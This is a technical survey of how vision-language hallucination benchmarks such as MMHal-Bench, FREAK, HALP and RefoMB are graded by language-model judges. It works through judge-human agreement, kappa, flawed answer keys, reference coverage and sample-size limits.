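A rough calculation suggests that the judge still did well. It flagged about 11% of answers across the eight models. If the 200 sampled answers had the same share of hallucinations, about 22 were hallucinated, and a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the consensus on 89% of the sample. The actual judge disagreed with the consensus on 6 answers. Even if all six were hallucinations it missed, its kappa would be about 0.83, though it would have caught only 73% of the hallucinated answers.

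Such a judge is good enough to label most of the dataset, but less suitable for measuring very low hallucination rates. It flagged 0.87% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to questions about relationships between objects. If it missed hallucinations in another 3% of those answers, the true rate would be more than four times as high.

*SciEGQA* (2025), a scientific question-answering dataset, does report kappa. Its judges also received the question, the key and the answer, and their majority vote agreed with human reviewers on 184 of 200 answers (92%). The kappa was 0.80, which only just reaches Krippendorff's threshold for reliable data, even though the task should suit judges well.

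### A judge that gets the image but must not use it

*FREAK* has 799 free-form questions about realistic images, each with one detail that defies common sense, such as a traffic light with green at the top. Its judge, GPT-5 mini, receives the image, the correct answer and typical wrong answers, but has to grade from the text alone. According to the paper, the judge should take only a rough impression from the image because it does not always understand these images correctly either.

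The judge can therefore see the image but is instructed to grade as if it had only the text. It is unclear whether it follows this instruction, because the paper does not report how its verdicts would change without the image.

The judge labels each answer "correct", "typical" for the expected common-sense mistake, or "wrong" for any other mistake. People graded between 100 and 114 answers from each of 13 models and agreed with the judge on 91.1% of them on average. Agreement rises to 95.0% when the two types of mistake count as one, so a little under half of the disagreements were only about which type of mistake the model had made.

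The averages hide a large difference between models. On whether an answer was right or wrong, the judge and the people disagreed about 1 of 114 answers from GLM-4.5V and 13 of 106 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With samples this small, much of the variation among the 13 models could be chance, but a gap that wide probably isn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro also has the highest score on the benchmark, 45.5% against 43.0% for o3 in second place. The paper does not report the direction of the disagreements, but if all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's went the same way, correcting them would move its overall score by about five points, twice its lead.

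| Source | What the judge received | Answers people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | question, key, answer | all answers from two models | totals within 0.2 and 2.3 points |
| VisionThink | question, key, answer | 1,000 | no misclassifications |
| HALP | question, key, answer | 200 | 97% agreement |
| FREAK | image, question, key, typical wrong answer, answer | 100 to 114 for each of 13 models | 91% agreement, or 95% on right or wrong |

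None of these four papers states whether the people who checked the grades looked at the images. This hardly matters for checking whether an answer such as "oranges" matches the key, since that doesn't require the image. But if the checkers used only the key, their agreement with the judge isn't evidence that the key was right.

### When the judge disagrees with the key

A judge's own answer may also conflict with the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text-only questions. The study replaced each correct key with a wrong one and used answers written to match either the old key or the new one. Judges had to grade by whichever key they received. With random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Across the judges, accuracy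 fell most on answers that matched the new key, which they often marked wrong.

This could be a problem for benchmarks like FREAK, where the answer key is designed to contradict common sense. Because red is normally at the top of a traffic light, a judge might reject a model's correct answer that the top light is green. Firmer instructions only reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

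The effect may be smaller in practice. Random replacements are often absurd, and GPT-4o still scored 77.1% when the wrong keys were plausible. Newer judges also do much better. With random replacements, GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not test GPT-5 mini, FREAK's judge, but it also has the help of seeing the common-sense answer labelled as a mistake. In HallusionBench, the judge's scores on edited images were within a point of the human scores for both models, perhaps because a judge comparing one "yes" with another is unlikely to draw on its own knowledge of the facts.

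### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

A judge that follows the key faithfully will reproduce every mistake in it. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) measured how common such mistakes are in POPE, the test of whether an object is present in an image. POPE takes its keys from the annotations of a standard image dataset. Two people re-examined all 500 images and agreed on new labels.

| Original key | Key was right | Key was wrong | Ambiguous |
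|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" keys included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Wrong "no" keys mostly came from easy-to-miss objects, such as people in the background. The ambiguous questions depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" keys, so about 5.5% of them are wrong overall. A model that saw every image perfectly would score about 94% on the unambiguous questions, even if its answers were matched to the keys without error. HALP takes 1,230 of its questions from POPE. If those have the same error rate, about 68 of their keys are wrong, and on these questions the keys would cause more errors than a judge that misgrades 3% of answers.

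Wrong keys can also change how models rank. POPE ranks models by F1, which combines the share of the objects a model reports that are in the image with the share of the objects in the image that it reports. After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth of 17 models, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model answers "yes" more readily, so it had gained more from keys that listed objects the images did not contain. Neuhaus and Hein had to recheck the images to find these errors, because comparing answers with the keys would not have revealed them.

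The key to a free-form question may also be right but too narrow. Someone might reasonably say that the woman at the stall is selling "fruit", or name only one of several things on the table. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* finds that judges with only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges does not help, because they all make the same mistake. *FREAK* deals with some of these cases by marking alternative phrases in the key, and an answer needs to match only one of them.

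Human results on FREAK's test give a rough idea of how many of its questions may be faulty. A hundred undergraduates each answered about 18 questions while looking at the images, and got 86.7% right. In about 7% of cases they gave the common-sense answer, probably because they missed the unusual detail in the image. Another 6% or so of their answers were wrong in some other way, which might reflect carelessness, an ambiguous question or an error in the answer key.

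### False remarks after a correct answer

Suppose a model is asked what a woman is selling, and it answers that she is selling oranges and that there is a metal scale next to them. The answer key is "oranges", so the judge marks the answer as correct. The model did answer the question correctly, but it hallucinated the scale, and the judge had no way to detect that.

The prompts deal with such remarks in different ways. In HallusionBench, an answer passes if it doesn't conflict with the key, but when the key is just "yes", few remarks can conflict with it. VisionThink's judge is supposed to reject an answer to an open-ended question if the answer introduces factual inaccuracies, but it has only the key to check them against. FREAK's judge must fail an answer if its analysis contradicts the key, even if its conclusion is right. This rule catches some false explanations, but not an invented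 object elsewhere in the picture.

HALP is affected most because its labels are supposed to show whether a response contains any hallucination. Its judge should flag objects that are not in the image and accept correct details that go beyond the answer key, but it cannot distinguish the two without the image. The judge is also instructed to be lenient and pass whatever it has no reason to flag, so most false additions probably go through.

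A wordy model and a terse one can get the same score against an answer key, even if the wordy one includes a made-up claim in half its answers. This makes no difference for one-word replies to yes-or-no questions. It matters more for the open-ended fifth of HALP's questions and for any model that explains its answers at length (a later section gives measured rates of extra false claims).

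## MMHal-Bench and grading from a list of objects

MMHal-Bench consists of open questions about photographs. Instead of the photograph, its judge gets a list of object names and one answer written by a person. Sun and colleagues released the benchmark in September 2023, and researchers still use it in 2026. In the original check, the judge agreed with people on 94% of answers, but the check covered two models that hallucinated in most of their answers, so it is weak evidence about how well the judge grades current models. Researchers who later checked the judge on other models trusted it less.

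### The questions and the scale

The benchmark has 96 questions, each with its own photograph. They combine eight types of question with twelve topics, such as food, furniture and vehicles. Sun and colleagues give an example of each type, with a wrong answer from LLaVA.

| Type | Question | Human answer | LLaVA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | What colour is the hydrant cap? | yellow | red |
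| Absent object | Is the jam strawberry? | there is no jam | yes |
| Comparison | Which device is larger? | the iPod touch, on the left | the iPod is larger than the cell phone |
| Counting | How many oysters are there? | five | three |
| Spatial relation | Where is the yellow boat relative to the white yacht? | in front | behind |
| Environment | Indoors or outdoors? | indoors, in an ice stadium | outdoors, on a frozen lake |
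| Description | Describe the image in detail | a book, a pen and a television showing a man in a park | a man in a suit sits watching television |
| Other | What is the book called? | "Proverbial Philosophy" | "The Over-Soul" |

Sun and colleagues wrote new questions for images from the validation and test parts of a public dataset, so that models would not have seen them in training. They designed the questions to make the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA hallucinate. Other models also found the questions hard, but this selection puts the larger LLaVA at a disadvantage. It scored 1.11 out of 6, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 1.55. Comparisons with the larger LLaVA therefore overstate how well newer models do, because the questions were not chosen based on those models' failures.

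The judge gives each answer one score for both informativeness and hallucination.

| | Very informative | Somewhat informative | Not informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 5, or 6 with good analysis | 4 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Papers usually report the average score and the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers scoring below 3. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other. The larger version of LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained with human feedback, averaged 2.53, against 2.43 for the model it started from. But its hallucination rate was also slightly higher, at 57% against 55%.

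### One question through the prompt

The prompt defines hallucination, gives five worked examples and explains the scoring scale. The judge then receives the object list, the question, the human answer and the model's answer, and writes a short explanation before giving its score.

One photograph in the paper shows people with luggage, and the question is where it was taken. The object list is "Clothing, Luggage and bags, Man, Building, Woman, Person". The human answer, based on a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan, is that this is an airport in Houston. LLaVA-RLHF's answer was the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston. Its answer also described a large sign with the airport's name, several people, handbags and suitcases.

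A judge can use the two reference texts to confirm the airport, the city, the people and the bags, but not the baggage claim area or the sign with the airport's name. Knowing the city isn't enough to confirm the name, because Houston has more than one airport. The answer deserves a 5 or 6 if those details are right and a 2 if any is wrong. Sun and colleagues print it as an example of a helpful answer but don't give its score.

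The examples in the prompt don't give the judge a usable rule for such details. In one, a model describes a brown dog lying near the water on a beach. The human answer mentions the dog and the beach, but neither the dog's colour nor any water. The prompt's explanation labels the model's answer as hallucinated because there is no water in the image, but does not count "brown" as an error. Whoever wrote the explanation presumably looked at the photograph, which the judge cannot do.

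### What the 94% agreement covers

The check compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of humans on answers from two models, the larger LLaVA and IDEFICS 80B. GPT-4 flagged 84% of LLaVA's answers and 61% of IDEFICS's, or about 73% on average. A judge that flagged every answer would therefore have reached roughly 73% agreement.

If people flagged the same share as GPT-4, chance agreement would be 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61, which gives

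kappa = (0.94 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.85

This is above Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold. If 10% of answers contained hallucinations, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.67, barely enough for tentative conclusions. Rates nearly that low are now realistic. In the 2026 tests by Jeong and colleagues, the judge flagged 15 of 96 answers (15.6%) from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

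Sun and colleagues do not report how many people did the grading, how many answers they graded or whether they looked at the images. They also do not report whether GPT-4 was too harsh or too lenient when it disagreed with people. The direction of the disagreements matters most for a model with few hallucinations. Suppose the check covered all 192 answers from the two models, GPT-4 flagged 140 of them, and people disagreed with GPT-4 on 12. The table shows what each direction would imply, using the correction formula from earlier, for a model with 15.6% of its answers flagged.

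| The 12 disagreements | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations that GPT-4 missed | 92% | 100% | 17% |
| Six missed, six wrongly flagged | 96% | 88% | 5% |
| All sound answers that GPT-4 flagged | 100% | 81% | below zero |

The calculation is only illustrative, because Jeong and colleagues used a different judge on a different model. But it shows that when a judge with 94% agreement grades a good model, nearly all of the judge's flags could be right, or most of them could be wrong.

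The paper does not break the agreement down by question type either. Seven of the eight types ask something fairly specific that the human answer will often resolve, so the judge's task is close to matching an answer key. The open descriptions, which are only 12 of the 96 questions, are a much harder test of the reference. If all 12 disagreements fell on the two models' 24 descriptions, the judge would be wrong about half of them and still agree with people 94% of the time overall.

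The human verdicts may also contain errors. In a separate part of the project, crowdworkers chose the better of two answers, mainly by which hallucinated less, and agreed with each other 69% of the time. Choosing between two similar answers is probably harder than deciding whether one contains a hallucination, but the disagreement suggests that a single person's verdict is not fully reliable.

### Later checks by people

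Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *RLHF-V* that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the benchmark's written annotations were incomplete. They kept GPT-4's informativeness scores but had people judge hallucination.

People found hallucinations in 64% of InstructBLIP's answers, while GPT-4 had flagged 58% for both InstructBLIP models that Sun and colleagues tested. For LLaVA, people found hallucinations in 71% of answers, while GPT-4 had flagged 76% and 84% for the model's two sizes. GPT-4 may therefore have been too lenient with InstructBLIP and too harsh with LLaVA. This is weak evidence, because the two teams may have graded different answers and most of the gaps are small for a 96-question test.

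Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, reviewed the benchmark's results for a comparison between two models after their own models got unexpected scores. They disagreed with the benchmark's score in 21 of 96 cases (22%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 31%). The judge had passed some answers with hallucinations and flagged some valid ones, and in many cases it had underrated how helpful an answer was.

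This is not directly comparable with the 6% disagreement in the original check, because Amirloo and colleagues were assessing scores, not just yes-or-no verdicts, and were looking for problems. They found that the judge sometimes marked entirely correct answers as hallucinated because the answers contained more detail than the references, and this explanation fits the way the judge works.

### Evasive answers score well

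By the rubric, a model that answered "I cannot tell from the image" to every question should get a 3 each time. Its hallucination rate would be zero, and its average score of 3.0 would beat every model in the 2023 results, where the highest score was 2.53. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score highly, and describe this as a trade-off between honesty and helpfulness.

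The prompt encourages the judge to accept such answers. One of its examples pairs the Houston photograph with a different response, which says the scene is the entrance of an airport terminal but that the image does not reveal the airport's location. The prompt explains that this response contains no false claims. But the human answer works out the city from the visible slogan, so the response is wrong about what the image shows. This time the judge could have found the error from the reference, but the example teaches it to ignore the error.

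Tolerating uncertainty is reasonable, since "I don't know" is better than an invented answer, but it makes scores harder to interpret when a training method also makes models say less. Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B on 5,000 of the human corrections from RLHF-V, and its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.95 to 3.25. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 81 to 72, and the share of known objects in the images that its captions mentioned fell from 68% to 65%. The model may well have become more accurate, but part of the MMHal-Bench gain could come from giving less information.

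Jeong and colleagues guard against this by reading hallucination rates alongside measures of how much a model still describes. The average MMHal-Bench score is not enough on its own, because an uninformative answer with no hallucination scores higher than a very informative one with a single mistake.

### How much 96 questions can show

A hallucination rate near 50% measured on 96 answers has a 95% interval of about ten points either way, and a single answer changes the rate by about one point.

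Many published improvements are much smaller than that. Jeong and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate from 51.0% to 49.0%, a difference of two answers. Huang, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *CHASD*, report a fall from 71% to 70% for LLaVA-1.5, a difference of one answer. Both papers also test their methods on other benchmarks, so the evidence for the methods does not depend on MMHal-Bench, but the MMHal-Bench rates add almost nothing to it.

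Comparing two methods on the same questions removes some of the noise, because both face the same difficult images, but a change must still be fairly large to be convincing. With InstructBLIP, Jeong and colleagues reduced the number of flagged answers from 53 to 47. If six answers improved and none got worse, a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If ten improved and four got worse, the difference would be the same, but the chance would be 18%. Readers need to know how many answers improved and how many got worse to tell which case is closer to the truth.

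Results by question type are even less precise, because each type has only 12 questions. A rate near 50% would have an interval of about 25 points either way. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports that its method had the highest rating on five of the eight types and improved on ordinary decoding in seven. A consistent improvement across types is more informative than any one of those ratings, but the original check does not show whether the judge is equally reliable on all types.

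### Changing the judge

Researchers now use MMHal-Bench's questions and prompt with different judge models. *Attention Reallocation* used GPT-4, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Jeong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also includes the 96 questions in a comparison of ways to choose a model's next word.

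Huang et al. and Jeong et al. both kept the original prompt, and neither grading protocol includes a new comparison with human graders. The human evidence for the scores therefore still comes from the 2023 check, which tested a different judge on weaker models.

Both papers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, with very different results.

| Judge | LLaVA-1.5: score | LLaVA-1.5: flagged | InstructBLIP: score | InstructBLIP: flagged |
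|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Sun and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 2.10 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues | 1.70 | 71% | 1.55 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Jeong and colleagues | 2.76 | 51% | 2.34 | 55% |

GPT-4o may be a much harsher judge than GPT-4.1 mini, but the answers they graded may also have differed, because each team generated its own. AMBER, a captioning test that uses no judge model, offers a rough check. Huang and colleagues found hallucinations in 31.5% of LLaVA-1.5's captions on AMBER, while Jeong and colleagues found them in 19.0%. Their results on CHAIR, the older object-counting measure, were close, at 50% and 53% of captions. Differences in how the teams ran the models could therefore explain part of the 20-point gap on MMHal-Bench, but these results cannot show how much.

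Both papers tested visual contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's predictions by comparing them with those it makes from a distorted image. The method raised LLaVA-1.5's rate substantially under both judges, from 71% to 81% with GPT-4o and from 51% to 66% with GPT-4.1 mini. Comparisons within each paper can therefore agree even when the rates differ between papers.

Amirloo and colleagues come closer to isolating the judge's effect on the scores. Using the same prompt and scale, they scored their models first with the original text-only GPT-4 and then with GPT-4o, which also received the image.

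| Model | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4o, with image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| LLaVA 1.6-13B | 3.23 | 3.18 |
| LLaVA 1.6-34B | 3.50 | 3.46 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B after mixed preference training | 2.83 | 3.10 |

Both judges ranked the three original models in the same order. After the training in the last row, the score fell by 0.12 with the text-only judge but rose by 0.35 with the other. In the paper's main results, five of the nine trained versions of the 7B model scored below the original with the text-only judge and above it with the other.

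All five reversals depend on the original model's score, which dropped from 2.95 to 2.75, so they are not independent. The differences are also small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2, an average over 96 questions has an interval of roughly 0.4 either way. Amirloo and colleagues compared the new version with human assessments and judged it closer to the true hallucinations. But they changed the judge model and added the image at the same time, so the improvement could come from either.

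To measure the effect of the judge model alone, researchers would need to save one set of answers and have several judges grade it from the same text. This would take only 96 gradings per judge for each model they test.

Small choices in the scoring code also affect the results. Jeong and colleagues give an answer 0, which counts as a hallucination, if the judge's output does not contain exactly one valid score. They apply this rule to every method, but each such failure adds about a percentage point to the reported hallucination rate. A paper that repeated the grading instead would get a lower rate from the same answers.

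## RefoMB and the effect of longer descriptions

If a judge makes mistakes because its reference leaves too much out, a longer reference may help. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RefoMB, a benchmark whose image descriptions average 706 words. Human annotators accepted 96 of 100 verdicts from its text-only judge, compared with 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench. But the two benchmarks differ in much more than reference length, so this doesn't show that the longer descriptions caused the improvement. Later work on detailed captions gives clearer evidence that longer references help, at least for spotting what an answer leaves out.

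### How the descriptions were written

RefoMB has 120 images, each with three instructions. The images come from seven existing benchmarks, including MMHal-Bench. The instructions range from reading text and counting people to describing a mood or writing a story.

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, drafted the image descriptions. It answered six prompts about each image, covering different aspects such as style, events and individual objects, each with a requested minimum of 700 words. GPT-4 merged the answers into one text. Annotators then added details and corrected errors over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students checked each description. Annotators earned an average of $10 an hour and needed English equivalent to a TOEFL score of 110 out of 120.

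These descriptions cover less of the image than their word counts suggest. A 747-word description of a family crossing a street mentions the dots on the mother's umbrella and a maintenance hole cover in the corner. MMHal-Bench's references rarely include such detail. But the description also explains what zebra crossings are for, and its last 200 or so words are about the mood and the quality of the photography.

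Some of that is useful, because RefoMB also includes a question about the atmosphere the street photograph conveys. Another photograph shows pupils working out sums on a blackboard, and its description includes the answers. When the instruction is to solve the sums, the judge can check the response against those answers.

Yu and colleagues do not report how long the descriptions took. In *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024), annotators who also started from machine drafts needed about 800 seconds to write about 170 words. At that pace, a 706-word description would take 55 minutes, and one pass over RefoMB's 120 images would cost about $1,100. Later passes should be quicker, since three people improving the same text in turn in *ImageInWords* produced 20% more text in 30% less time than people working separately. The cost is affordable for a benchmark, but a single pass over 100,000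 training images would cost more than $900,000.

### What the judge does with them

The judge, GPT-4, receives the description, the instruction and two answers, one from the model being tested and one from GPT-4V. It decides which answer is more trustworthy, based on the number of hallucinations, and which is more helpful. It then picks an overall winner or declares a tie.

The prompt defines a hallucination as anything that conflicts with the description or does not appear in it. It also states that the description covers everything in the picture, and offers the judge an imaginary tip of $100,000 for each additional hallucination found. This wording pushes *q* towards 1 in the earlier coverage calculation, so the judge should catch most invented details but also flag true ones that the description omits.

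*Frames2LoRA* (2026), which grades video captions against a reference, uses the opposite rule. It penalizes extra details only if they contradict the reference, so it does not penalize true additions or most invented ones.

RefoMB's rule favours answers that say less, because they give the judge fewer details to flag. On the 99 instructions used for the main results, a 12-billion-parameter model trained with the RLAIF-V method had a trustworthiness win rate of 58% against GPT-4V, but an overall win rate of 28%. The model may well hallucinate less than GPT-4V, but shorter or vaguer answers could also produce these results.

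GPT-4V may also have had an advantage, since the descriptions were developed from its own text. They are more likely to include details that GPT-4V tends to notice, and any errors that annotators missed could match errors in its answers. This would make other models look worse, so it doesn't explain why the trained model beat GPT-4V on trustworthiness. But it does make GPT-4V a poor choice of comparison model.

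### 96 verdicts against 85

To compare the two benchmarks, Yu and colleagues collected answers from six models, including two of their own, and sampled 100 pairs of answers from each benchmark. On RefoMB, the judge compared the two answers directly. On MMHal-Bench, it scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score won. Annotators then marked whether they agreed with each verdict.

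| | MMHal-Bench | RefoMB |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 38 | 45 |
| Losses | 28 | 46 |
| Ties | 34 | 9 |
| Verdicts that annotators accepted | 85 | 96 |

The 95% interval for the difference in acceptance is

0.11 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.96 × 0.04/100) = 0.11 ± 0.08

or roughly 3 to 19 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, although its size is very uncertain. The interval also treats the pairs as independent, which they may not be if several of them share an image.

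RefoMB's more even split between wins and losses, which the supplement to *RLAIF-V* presents as a further advantage, is not evidence of reliability. The researchers sampled from all combinations of models in both orders, so wins and losses should be about equal on either benchmark. On MMHal-Bench, the order cannot affect which score is higher, so the 38 to 28 split must come from the sampling.

The ties matter more. MMHal-Bench uses whole-number scores from 0 to 6, so two answers of somewhat different quality often get the same score. An annotator who slightly prefers one may reject the tie, even if the judge found every hallucination in both. If annotators rejected 4% of the 66 MMHal-Bench verdicts that named a winner, about the same rate as on RefoMB, that would be about 3 rejections, and the other 12 would be ties. Rejecting about a third of the 34 ties would therefore explain the entire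 gap, even if longer descriptions had no benefit. The supplement does not report how many of the rejected verdicts were ties.

The questions also differed. MMHal-Bench's were designed to make one model hallucinate, while an eighth of RefoMB's are creative writing tasks, where an annotator could reasonably accept either winner. Since RefoMB borrowed some of its images from MMHal-Bench, the researchers could have run a much cleaner experiment by writing long descriptions for MMHal-Bench's images and having the judge grade the same answers twice, once with each reference.

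The annotators were also reviewing verdicts they had already seen, which may have raised acceptance on both benchmarks. The increase might be larger on RefoMB if they read the judge's side-by-side analysis as well. The supplement does not report whether they did, how many annotators took part, or whether they looked at the images.

The judge can reach the correct verdict and still misidentify hallucinations. In one of the paper's examples, two answers describe a woman at a desk with a calculator and a book. One answer has her facing the viewer, and the judge called this a hallucination because the description says that her eyes are downcast and focused on the book. But a person can face the viewer while looking down. The judge may still have chosen the better answer, so an annotator could fairly have agreed with its verdict. The 96% therefore measures how often people accept the judge's choice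 of winner, and the judge's error rate on individual claims could be much higher than 4%.

The paper's main results allow another rough check, because they include scores for 20 models and model variants on MHumanEval, a test in which people label the hallucinations. Ranking the models by MMHal-Bench's hallucination rate gives a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human results, where 1 would mean an identical order. For RefoMB's trustworthiness score, the correlation is 0.61 (or 0.67 using the different RefoMB score that the supplement gives for one model). This doesn't support the idea that RefoMB is closer to human judgment. It doesn't show that RefoMB is worse either, because the comparison favours MMHal-Bench, which supplied 96 of MHumanEval's 146 questions.

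RefoMB's scores are also noisy. When the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model chose the best of 32 sampled answers, its trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V was 55.7% on the 99 instructions in the main results and 48.7% on the other 261.

### Why the judge did not get the image

Yu and colleagues considered using GPT-4V as a sighted judge but decided against it because it hallucinated too much. In their experience, it was regularly wrong about which objects were present and how many there were. They do not report measurements comparing it with the judge they used. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so their objection is weak evidence about sighted judges in 2026. A later section covers experiments that remove or restore the image.

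Using GPT-4V to draft the references is consistent with rejecting it as a judge, because people can correct a description once and then use it to grade any number of models. A judge that sees the image can repeat its errors of perception with every new answer, and nobody checks them.

### Longer references in caption scoring

In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of controlled comparison that RefoMB lacks. They changed the reference but kept the same scoring method, DCScore, and measured how well its scores correlated with human ratings of 500 captions.

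| Reference | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Short captions | 0.547 |
| Written by InstructBLIP | 0.606 |
| Detailed, written by GPT-4o | 0.650 |
| Detailed, written by people | 0.661 |

Detailed references clearly did better than short ones. The difference between GPT-4o's descriptions and the human ones, which came from *ImageInWords*, is too small to mean much with 500 captions. If that holds more widely, expensive human descriptions may not be necessary as references.

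But DCScore splits a caption into small claims and has GPT-4o check each one against the image. It uses the reference only to measure how complete the caption is. A better reference therefore improved the part of the score that measures completeness. The experiment cannot show whether a longer description helps a judge that cannot see the image catch false claims.

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a text-only judge with exhaustive human captions for 300 images. One caption, of an amusement park, has 545 words. Annotators broke the captions into 14,965 checklist items, about 50 per image, and a second annotator reviewed them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marks each item as correct, wrong or not mentioned in the model's caption. One score is the share of items the model's caption mentions, and the other, precision, is the share of mentioned items it gets right.

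As with *CAPability*, the judge checks only the listed items, so invented details that are not on the list do not lower precision. Precision also depends on which items a model mentions. GPT-5.5 mentioned 72.8% of the items and got 79.0% of those right, while Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned 68.5% and got 86.1% of those right. GPT-5.5 may be less accurate, or it may have mentioned more of the difficult details.

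Liu and colleagues validated the scores by training other models on captions from ten captioning models. Precision strongly predicted how well the resulting image generators performed. Its association with hallucination in the resulting vision-language models was weaker and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). These results suggest the scores are useful for choosing training data but don't measure how often the judge's individual verdicts are right.

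*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct human evidence for a text-only scorer of the same name, tested on descriptions of artworks. Experts at the US National Gallery of Art had already written the reference descriptions for accessibility, and these average 251 words. PoSh breaks the reference and the model's description into objects, attributes and relations, then uses a language model to check whether each element of one text appears in the other. Elements found only in the model's description count as mistakes, and those found only in the reference count as omissions.

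Art history students compared 600 pairs of descriptions while looking at the artwork and the reference. PoSh matched their choice, including ties, in 60.7% of cases for mistakes, 62.7% for omissions and 70.7% for overall quality. Choosing by length alone matched them in 30.5%, 37.8% and 38.0%. The students did not agree strongly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.41 and 0.51, well below the lower of his two thresholds.

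The 70.7% is much lower than RefoMB's 96%. Long descriptions of complex paintings are probably harder to compare than most of RefoMB's answers. The students also made their own choices instead of approving a verdict, as in RefoMB. However, they read a reference labelled as correct, which may have made them more likely to agree with a scorer that relies on it.

Other students marked the exact words that were wrong or missing in 300 descriptions. PoSh scored 0.58 at finding the mistakes and 0.68 at finding the omissions, while random marking scored about 0.50 for both. Mistakes were rarer, which may account for some of the difference. But a text-only scorer can find omissions by comparing the description with the reference, whereas some mistakes can only be confirmed by looking at the picture. Ananthram and colleagues checked the scorer's question-answering step by hand and found that some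 errors came from correct details that the reference did not mention.

The students earned $22 an hour and took about 5 minutes to make each comparison and 18 minutes to mark each description word by word. At those rates, the 600 comparisons cost about $1,100 and the 300 marked descriptions about $2,000.

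## An audit of hallucination benchmarks by the methods of psychological testing

Psychologists check that an intelligence or personality test gives stable scores and that the scores reflect the trait it is meant to measure. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Hallucination Benchmarks for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied similar checks to six hallucination benchmarks. Two of these, MMHal-Bench and GAVIE, use text-only judges that give graded scores, and their results matched human results less closely than those of the yes-or-no tests did. Yan and colleagues then built a replacement, HQH, which did well. However, most of the checks compare whole models, so a benchmark can pass them even if its judge is often wrong about individual answers.

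### The four measures

The framework, called HQM, measures two kinds of reliability and two kinds of validity.

- **Test-retest reliability:** the researchers run the benchmark twice with different random seeds and correlate the two sets of scores.
- **Parallel-forms reliability:** they reword the questions and correlate the new scores with the old ones.
- **Criterion validity:** people look at the images and grade the models' answers to 100 questions from each benchmark, and the researchers correlate the benchmark's scores with the human results.
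- **Content validity:** people check what share of the questions and answer keys are accurate and unambiguous.

The first three are Pearson correlations across models:

*r* = Cov(*S*, *S*′) / (*σ*_S × *σ*_S′)

Here *S* contains one score per model, and *S*′ contains the same models' scores from the other run, from the reworded questions, or from the human graders. A value of 1 means the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

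Yan and colleagues tested 20 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from nine families of open models, including LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. To save money, they used GPT-3.5 in the first version of the paper wherever a benchmark needed a GPT judge.

| Benchmark | Task | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes-or-no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | yes-or-no | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
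| HallusionBench | yes-or-no | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| AMBER, captions | captioning | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | captioning | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | open questions | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| GAVIE | open questions | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| HQH | open questions | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The latest version, retitled *Measuring the Measurers*, uses GPT-4o as the judge. Criterion validity is now 0.75 for MMHal-Bench, 0.79 for GAVIE and 0.96 for HQH, and test-retest reliability is 0.88, 0.91 and 0.998 respectively. With about 20 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.90, so these results don't show that GAVIE is more valid than MMHal-Bench, though HQH's lead over both is more convincing.

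### Repeating and rewording the questions

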